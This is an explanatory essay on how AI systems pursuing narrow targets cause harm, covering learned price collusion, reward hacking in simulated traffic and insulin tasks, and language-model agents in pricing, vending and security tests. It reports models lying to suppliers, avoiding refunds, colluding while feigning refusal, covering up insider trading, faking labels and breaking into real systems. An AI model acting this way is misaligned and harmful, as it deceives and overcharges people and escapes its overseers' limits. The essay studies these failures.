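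### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The simulated batteries follow a fixed rule, but a program can also learn its rule by trial and error. In Q-learning, a common method, the program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can distinguish and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation, both immediately and later. After every action, the program updates one cell:

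new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *ρ* × best estimate in the next situation)

Here *α* is the weight on the latest result and *ρ* is the weight on future profit. Suppose the old estimate is 50, the action earns 8, and the best estimate in the next situation is 60. With *α* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (8 + 57) = 51.5.

The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Occasionally it explores by choosing an action at random, and it does so less often over time. It is a simple optimiser because it has no model of its competitors or of the market.

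In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices in competition with one another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that the programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any program that undercut the others.

Prices can stay high if sellers punish each other for undercutting. Suppose two shops use programs to set their prices, and each shop earns €10 a day when both charge a high price and €6 when both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns €15 that day. If the other shop responds with three days of low prices, the first earns 15 + 6 + 6 + 6 = €33 over four days, less than the €40 it would have earned by keeping its price high. Each program seeks only its own shop's profit, and the higher prices customers pay are a side effect.

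### Speculators that learn to trade less

It is harder to see how this could happen in a financial market, where traders can't observe one another's orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested it in a simulated market where a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, trades in each period. The market has four kinds of participant:

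- Speculators know what the asset will be worth at the end of the period. There are at least two, and in the experiments they are Q-learning programs.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news. They buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sets the price. It observes the total orders from speculators and noise traders but cannot tell them apart, and it tries to keep both its own holdings and its pricing errors small.

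In a simplified version, an asset is usually worth 100, but two speculators know that this one is worth 112. There is no noise, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1.

| Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each (competition) | 108 | 16 each |
| 3 each (cartel) | 106 | 18 each |
| 4.5 and 3 (one breaks ranks) | 107.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |

When each speculator buys 4 units, neither can gain by changing only its own order. Both would earn more if each bought 3, but either could then gain by buying more at the other's expense. Dou and colleagues define collusion by two features: profits above the competitive level, and a short-term gain from deviating that costs the others money.

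They measure its extent as

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ)

where *π* is the speculators' actual profit, *π*ᴺ their profit under competition and *π*ᴹ their profit as a perfect cartel. If each speculator in the example earned 17, Δ would be 0.5.

Three other measures capture the effect on the market. Mispricing is the gap between the asset's value and its expected price. In the example, this gap is 4 under competition and 6 under the cartel. Price informativeness compares the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the noise traders' orders. Liquidity is higher when a random order has less effect on what the market maker has to hold.

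The programs earned more than the competitive profit in a wide range of simulated markets. The more they colluded, the less liquid the market was and the less its prices reflected the asset's value. Dou and colleagues found two ways the programs came to collude, and called them "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

#### Learned punishment

At first the programs choose mostly at random, and large orders do well against random opponents. As the programs explore less, they all begin to place large orders, and profits fall to the competitive level. Occasional exploration then reveals that small orders earn more after the price has moved only moderately. When all the programs place small orders, the price again moves moderately, so they keep placing small orders.

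After a large price move, however, large orders still have the highest estimates, and every program switches to them for a while. A program that departs from the others' behaviour can therefore set off a period of aggressive trading that lowers profits for all of them. This works as a punishment, although none of the programs has a concept of punishing a rival.

This kind of collusion depends on speculators being able to infer from prices what the others did. In the example, a speculator who deviates raises the price from 106 to 107.5. This would be easy to detect if random orders typically moved the price by 0.1, but not if they moved it by 10. Dou and colleagues prove that it is impossible to collude in this way when there is too much noise.

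They also prove that this collusion is impossible when there are too few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives, so speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. As a result, the price reveals too little about whether one of them has stopped colluding.

#### Biased learning

In noisy markets, the programs collude because they underestimate the profit from large orders. Suppose a large order earns 50 or loses 30 with equal probability, for an average of 10, while a small order always earns 8. A program starts with correct estimates, counts only immediate profit and uses a learning rate of *α* = 0.1. After one loss, its estimate for the large order drops to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. This is below its estimate of 8 for the small order, so if the program has stopped exploring,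 it never places a large order again.

A lucky result raises the estimate to 14, so the program keeps placing large orders and later results correct the error. Unlucky results therefore have a more lasting effect, and the programs tend to abandon large orders too readily. A single program with this bias would miss out on profit, but when all of them have it, they trade less and earn more than they would under competition.

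More noise in prices strengthens collusion that comes from biased learning and weakens collusion that comes from learned punishment. A reform that made prices less noisy could therefore reduce the first kind and encourage the second. Having fewer speculators increases both.

Learned punishment is a clearer case of harm from a narrow target than biased learning, because each program pursues its target successfully and other traders bear the cost. In biased learning, the programs fail to maximise their own profit, and more accurate estimates would lead them to compete.

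#### Is it collusion?

In a Bloomberg column, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the paper says that the programs have no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that even Calvano and colleagues' terminology might exclude collusion that comes from biased learning. The choice of word matters for competition law, which looks mainly for communication or shared intent, but it doesn't change other traders' losses.

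### Do the results depend on slow learning and chosen settings?

Critics argue that programs may settle on high prices because they explore too little, and that the researcher decides how much they explore. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) attributes this view to Waltman and Kaymak and to Abada and Lambin. It adds that most studies finding collusion used Q-learning, and that some other studies found competition. The set of available prices may also affect the results. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which the programs' profits fell as the researchers allowed finer price steps.

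Yang (2025), who discussed the trading paper at a workshop, points out that it studies how programs behave once their learning has stabilised. A real market could change long before then.

Dou and colleagues responded to the first objection by varying the weight on recent results and how quickly exploration declines. Both kinds of collusion persisted across a broad range of values. Other researchers have tested newer algorithms, which replace the table with a neural network. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes one that learned to collude faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs. The 2021 review describes another that colluded sooner but ended with lower profits.

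To check whether programs are merely stuck at a high price, researchers can change a competitor's price and watch the response. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) did this with a neural-network program. The program lowered its price after the competitor's cut and generally raised it after an increase, as one would expect if it had learned to punish and forgive.

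These replies answer fairly well the claim that only slow Q-learning produces collusion, but they don't show how often collusion happens in real markets. The 2026 pricing paper leaves open whether the random trial and error in these experiments resembles how real pricing software learns. Real traders might also share more mistakes than simulated ones. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that agents trained on similar data, or built on the same language model, may make correlated errors, which a market designed for independent errors might not withstand.

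### Nine flawed targets

The trading programs optimised for profit, which is what their owners would have wanted. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) instead tested what happened as learning programs with deliberately flawed targets became more capable.

The researchers used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the video game Riverraid. For each task, they wrote a true score, which measured what the designer wanted, and one or more proxies for training. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced one measure with another or covered too small an area. The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters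 as the smallest.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true score fall as networks grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
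| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to worse true scores as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the decline was abrupt. Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the program's actions and the quality of its observations. One Riverraid proxy did no harm as the networks grew, but when they trained the program for longer, the true score rose at first and then fell, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of omitted attributes.

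#### The blocked slip road

In the clearest traffic case, cars on a slip road merge onto a busy highway. The program controls a few self-driving cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designer wants a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards a high average speed.

Small networks learn to merge, which slows the cars on the highway slightly. Larger networks stop the self-driving cars on the slip road so that nobody there can ever merge. The highway traffic no longer has to slow down, and because it includes most of the cars, the average speed rises.

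Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and two on the slip road, each with 6 km to go. If the two merge, they average 15 metres per second and the other 18 average 20. If the two stop instead, the other 18 can travel at 25.

| | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| The two cars merge | 19.5 m/s | 5 minutes 10 seconds |
| The two cars stay put for an hour | 22.5 m/s | At least 9 minutes 36 seconds |

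The average journey gets longer while the two cars remain stuck, but the average speed stays at 22.5. A car either merges or doesn't, which may be why the change was so abrupt. Someone who tested only small networks would have seen speed and journey times improve together, with no warning of the change.

These are still simple optimisers. The network that Pan and colleagues used as a trusted reference for this task had only four hidden units, and the larger networks had no information about roads beyond what they had learned in the simulator. A program evidently doesn't need a general model of the world to find a damaging shortcut, given enough training in an environment where the shortcut exists.

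The researchers tried to detect bad programs automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a bad program as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the blocked slip road, the three detectors in the main comparison scored 53%, 55% and 71%.

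### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a program that imitates human drivers. A proxy is reasonable if it is positively correlated with the true score in the situations that the base policy encounters. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs if a program trained on the proxy gets a lower true score than the base policy.

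In the traffic task, human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation does not reflect what happens when a program does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy reward that grows as the program departs from the base policy. The recommended penalty is weaker for a better proxy. Its strength is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation, and this square root falls from 0.8 when *r* is 0.6 to about 0.31 when *r* is 0.95.

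The way the departure is measured matters. If a program gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than usual every five minutes, each action is nearly normal, but the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues' preferred penalty compares how often the program and the base policy reach each combination of situation and action. The table gives true scores for both kinds of penalty. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

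| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True score | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The preferred penalty prevented the disaster in all three tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true score would have brought. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, perhaps because a good policy there has to differ a lot from the base policy. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true score, and a real designer would have no true score to guide that choice.

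### Repairing the target

A designer could instead correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that trains a program on the flawed proxy and compares its behaviour with a reference policy's. A judge says which of two runs is better. If the judge prefers the run with the lower proxy reward, the method learns a correction that mainly reduces the reward for the other run. It then retrains the program and repeats the process. In the traffic task, a few comparisons between blocked and flowing slip roads could reveal the flaw even if nobody had predicted it.

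By the end of training, the repaired proxies matched or beat every alternative method in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and small grid-world tasks, and the resulting programs outperformed the reference policy in all four. However, the experiments used the true score with random error added as the judge, and human judges might miss harms that the true score includes. In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when the researchers trained a program on the repaired proxy for longer than the method allowed for. The repair had removed only the flaws that earlier programs revealed, and further optimisation exposed others.

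Both approaches require running the program, which could be dangerous or expensive outside a simulator. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tried to write a good target before running the program, with help from the language model Gemini 3. They compared each target's ranking of 500 runs with the ranking by true score, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

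Asking the model to write the target directly often worked badly, even with a very detailed description of what the designer wanted. On one version of the pandemic task the result scored −0.14, slightly worse than with no description, and on one insulin task it scored 0.21. The scores rose to 0.32 and 0.84 when the model, given the same detailed descriptions, first proposed a few things to measure and then chose between pairs of imagined outcomes. The model seems to have been better at identifying a good outcome than at writing a formula for one, though 0.32 is still a poor match.

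### Where simplified worlds mislead

Simulations can reveal thresholds that accident reports would not show. Bruninx and colleagues found the point at which more batteries stopped saving money, and Pan and colleagues found the network size at which cars stopped merging. An accident investigator usually sees only one system, after it has crossed such a threshold. Simulations also record harmless cases, such as the four of the nine proxies that did no damage as the networks grew.

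Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to study reward hacking, so the proportion of five in nine depends on which flaws they chose to include and doesn't show what share of real proxies are dangerous.

Whether a result counts as "harm" also depends on how the researchers defined the true score. In Pan and colleagues' insulin task, the true score was the patient's expected costs and the flawed proxy was health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which the researchers priced at $0.32 a unit, against $1,350 for an emergency visit. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but treated health as the true goal and saving money as the flaw. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill used average speed, the proxy behind the blocked slip road, as one of their true scores for traffic. These choices are legitimate for testing a method, but a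 patient or driver would not always object to an outcome with a low "true" score.

The pandemic task raises a similar doubt. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true score fell only because the researchers had counted the political damage from restricting people before many were visibly ill. Some public health officials would probably prefer the larger network's policy.

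Simulators have bugs as well. Some of the Riverraid programs found a bug that stopped their plane at the start of a level while the game continued, so they received a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting. The proxy rewarded them for exploiting the bug, but fixing the code would prevent this. A program trained in a simulator and then moved to a real plant could fail because it had learned to rely on such a bug, and the failure would reveal little about the plant itself.

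Most of these simulations also leave out people who would react. The simulated Belgian batteries never change their rule, whereas the Dutch grid operator has changed its incentives, and battery companies there have good reason to move to another market. On a real highway, drivers stuck on a slip road would report the problem within minutes. Harms that are hard to see, such as slightly worse prices for every other trader, would probably last longer.

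## Tests and incidents involving capable AI planners

A pricing program that learns by trial and error has no information about competition law or its customers' welfare, but a large language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can explain what price-fixing is, whom it hurts and why it is illegal. When a company gives such a model tools and a long task, the model can plan capably and may foresee harms that its target leaves out. Researchers have tested whether models then avoid those harms, often by giving them a narrow commercial target.

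In an early example from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had a model act as a stock trader in a simulated company. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, reports that the model traded on inside information, meaning confidential news that could move a share's price, and then tried to cover this up. The attempted cover-up suggests that the model had some representation of who would object to the trade, which a percent-of-volume program does not have.

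### Two sellers told to maximise profit

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which language models set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each model received both prices and its own sales and profit. It also wrote plans and insights to read in the next round, because it had no other memory. The two models could not communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program.

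In the simulated market, a firm that charges *p*₁ against a competitor's *p*₂ sells

*q*₁ = 100 × *w*₁ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 1), where *w* = *e*^(4(2 − *p*))

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to make.

| Prices | Profits | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 each | 22.3 each | 94 |
| 1.92 each | 33.8 each | 73 |
| 1.65 and 1.92 | 41.0 and 19.7 | 84 |

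The competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. As in the simulated trading market, either firm can gain if it stops cooperating. If one cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.65, it earns 7 more per round while the other loses 14.

Every prompt in the main experiment instructed the model to treat maximising the user's long-run profit as its top priority. One version added that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither version mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

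Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times with OpenAI's GPT-4. Prices were consistently above the competitive level in both versions. With the prompt about selling more, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds and each firm's profit averaged 28.6. With the prompt about profitability, prices were higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the profitability prompt in another 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2. That profit is about 0.43 on the scale Dou and colleagues used for trading programs, where 0 is competition and 1 a perfect cartel. GPT-5.2 still kept prices above the competitive level, but it earned less from doing so than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

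#### Fear of a price war

The models' written plans give some idea of why prices stayed high. Of 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reran early rounds with the model's plan replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. The price rose by 0.039 on average over 3,024 trials. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038.

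This is good evidence that the written plans influenced the prices, which is not guaranteed with language models. But the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of a price war probably explains only part of the result.

The evidence that firms punished each other's price cuts is also modest. With the profitability prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one firm was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next round. With the other prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. A competitor would hardly notice either response, although a model could still have expected harsher punishment.

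The researchers also tried telling the model to prefer early profits to later ones. This should encourage price cuts, since a seller that cares less about the future has less to fear from retaliation. In 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as without the instruction, and the plans mentioned price wars more often. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all made the model focus more on it.

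#### Did the model recognise the harm?

Fish and colleagues searched the model's plans for fear of price wars rather than concern for customers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model recognised the harm while setting prices. It could recognise the harm when asked. In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it said it would not, because collusion is considered illegal and unethical. That answer would have reassured a shop owner, but it was a poor guide to how the model set prices.

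Anthropic's Claude 2.1, an older model, by contrast refused to continue in two of three runs of a trial with only one seller, on the ground that its advice might manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

Small changes in prompt wording also affected bids in auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders competed for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bid won. The bidders kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, at the auctioneer's expense, when told that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often. There were 12 runs with each prompt.

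The harm in these experiments came almost entirely from the narrow target. The models had accurate figures and followed their instructions, but customers paid more. The market was very simple, though, with two sellers, one product each and no new competitors.

### A year of running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. What happens to customers or suppliers affects the score only through its effect on that balance. In an "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location.

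The results have changed a good deal between models over 2026.

| Models tested | Price-fixing | Treatment of others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Organised a cartel with all three competitors | Avoided refunds and lied to suppliers |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations | Lied to a supplier about a rival quote |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (compared with Fable 5) | Formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs | Less deception than earlier Claude models |
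| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (July) | Agreed on minimum prices, then undercut them | Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 (September) | None | All three deceived suppliers |

Avoiding refunds was the clearest harm to customers. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World, a website about the Claude models. It also falsely told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from that firm, and got a 40% price cut. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 4.6 wrote afterwards that its "pricing coordination worked".

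Fable 5 provides the best evidence that a model can recognise a harm and cause it anyway. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", according to the news site NeuronFeed. It then pursued price-fixing under the name "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". In one case it publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match the other sellers' prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

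In the July test, the models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its competitors, and cut its prices while pretending to cooperate. This was dishonest towards the other sellers, but customers are better off when a price-fixing agreement fails, so a count of bad conduct is a poor measure of harm to customers.

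Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the newest results, from six solo runs per model and four arena games. None of the models colluded, but Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Four games are too few to show that price-fixing has stopped, and each model's chance of finding a willing partner varies between tests because the models in the arena change.

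#### Does bad conduct pay?

It is unclear whether bad conduct raises Vending-Bench scores. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less than Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* offers another explanation for the lower earnings. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning text, which filled its memory and forced it to condense its notes more often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

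In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of GPT-5.5. If a model can win honestly, the target does not force a capable model to cheat, and the model's choice of strategy matters more.

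### Losses in real businesses

AI models that have run real shops have mostly lost their owners' money. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* had Claude run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with a second AI agent as chief executive. Futurism reports that Claude started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters also talked Claude into giving away its entire stock. The article's headline describes a newer AI-run shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

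The kiosk failed because people could persuade the model to abandon its target, which is closer to incoherent error than to excessive persistence. A narrow target explains very little of the failure, since a program optimising only its bank balance would not have given away its stock.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays a developer's account from October 2026 of asking GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The model switched off every feature of the product and marked each one to be turned on again after the fixes. This left the product hard to attack but unusable, so it looks like reward hacking. The model did leave notes on what it had done, and the developer could presumably reverse it. The account is brief and second-hand, but nobody had set up the task as a test of the model's conduct.

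None of these live cases involves a trading desk or an industrial plant.

### Exploiting a measure despite broad knowledge

Dharna and colleagues collect cases of misconduct that arose while researchers were trying to do something else, and mostly leave out staged tests. They present 26 cases, 16 of them new accounts by the scientists involved. One case, useful for comparison, concerns an industrial-style controller with no broad knowledge.

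Researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma. The network learned to keep the plasma stable, which the physicists had doubted was possible. But Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalled that it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared that something would break and asked the team not to use that strategy again. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it successfully.

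The strain is a typical side effect. The network had no information about it, but a human engineer would have avoided those coils without being told. A language model might avoid them too, because its training data includes a great deal of engineering text.

Dharna and colleagues argue that broad knowledge does not remove the problem and can make it worse. In one of their cases, a language model wrote programming puzzles, and a second language model labelled the skills each one required, such as recursion or handling text. The system filed each puzzle under its combination of skills, and the aim was to fill every category.

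In one experiment, the researchers started the system with only three puzzles. The model that wrote new puzzles began adding comments that described them as needing sophisticated skills, although the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. A second model, which labelled the puzzles, copied these descriptions into its labels. The categories filled up, and the collection looked far more varied than it was. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code.

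The first model was capable enough at programming to write convincing false labels, which the tokamak network could not have done. Dharna and colleagues describe this as lying, but the case is stronger evidence of reward hacking than of intent to deceive. A system that keeps whatever comments the labeller accepts could favour misleading ones without any such intent.

### Security tests that reached real systems

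In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. The incidents spanned seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each.

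| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped once it recognised that they were real |
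| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic found that the models showed biased reasoning, disregarding or misreading evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, which it defines as willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It has examined the first three incidents in depth and the fourth only briefly.

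#### Evidence that the model discounted

Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. To test whether it could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each piece of information from the run separately to other copies of the model. These copies judged 79% of the items to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time.

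Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. Later in the run, that share fell close to zero, even though there was more evidence by then that its surroundings were real.

The researchers then replayed parts of the run with changes to what the model could see.

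| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger hints that the internet was real | The model said it might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before |
| A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | The model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
| A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next step | The model stopped 90% of the time |
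| The same reminder three steps earlier | The model stopped 40% of the time |

The last two rows suggest a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighed an instruction it had just received.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. The research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real and reached the wrong conclusion before correcting itself. In most replays it did not stop, so the good outcome may have been luck.

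#### How much was the target to blame?

These incidents involved several kinds of failure. One was a human configuration mistake that left the internet connection open, which made the statement about internet access false. If the connection had been closed, no outside organisation would have been harmed. The 737 MAX crashes were similar in that a correct vane reading would have prevented them.

The false statement is a weaker excuse for Mythos 5 than the faulty sensor was for MCAS, because Mythos 5 explained away plenty of correct information, while MCAS received nothing that could have corrected the false reading. This kind of conduct also did not require the configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised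 actions there.

Although Mythos 5 hid none of its actions, it seems to have been less candid when it expected people to read its answers. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the follow-up question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has revised its view once. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own words. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

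Newer models still behave badly, though less often. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

### Do the tests invite the behaviour?

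A sceptic could argue that a model told to maximise profit in an obviously artificial world is only playing the part it was given. Some prompts also put pressure on the model to perform. In the arena game that Claude Mythos Preview played, the prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's role in Anthropic's testing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation does not prove a model would behave the same way in a live business.

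Testers can also play a larger role than it first appears. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a worker on a hiring site that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers suggested hiring someone and typed in the messages themselves, although the lie was the model's own idea.

The objection applies most strongly to using these tests to predict how often models will misbehave at work. Andon Labs chose an environment with tempting opportunities and no police, and the rates of 9 in 12 and 4 in 12 apply only there. Fish and colleagues' results show how much a sentence or two can change the outcome even when the main instruction stays the same.

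The instruction to maximise profit does not fully explain the models' conduct, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 formed cartels at very different rates in the same simulations. Fish and colleagues' prompts were also close to what an ordinary shop owner might write, and contained no threats or suggestions of anything improper. "Maximise profit" is an incomplete target, but businesses use it and usually rely on employees to know what it leaves out. The tests show that some models had the relevant knowledge, but it did not limit how they pursued the target.

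The security incidents partly address the objection, since the harm was real and nobody had planned it. Anthropic connects the two kinds of evidence, citing Fable 5's excuses for price-fixing as an earlier, milder example of the biased reasoning it found in Mythos 5. But the incidents were also partly invited, because the prompts asked the models to break into a computer system and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it normally applies to released models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack.

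The incidents don't establish a failure rate either. Anthropic found the first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious apart from the fourth. Dividing seven bad runs by either number would be misleading, because most of those runs never put a model in a position where finishing the task meant attacking a real system.

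## How the failures of simple optimisers and capable planners differ

The 2010 stock market crash and the 2026 security incidents both involved a system that kept pursuing its task even as this harmed other people. But the systems failed in different ways, and the difference affects how to prevent future failures. The table compares simple optimisers with capable planners on six points, with one case for each.

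| | Simple optimisers | Capable planners |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system foresee the harm? | No. The 2010 selling program measured volume, not how many buyers were left. | Often. Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and then pursued it. |
| How does harm change with competence? | Skill usually reduces it and authority increases it. Boeing raised MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. | No clear trend. GPT-5.2 kept prices closer to the competitive level than GPT-4 had. |
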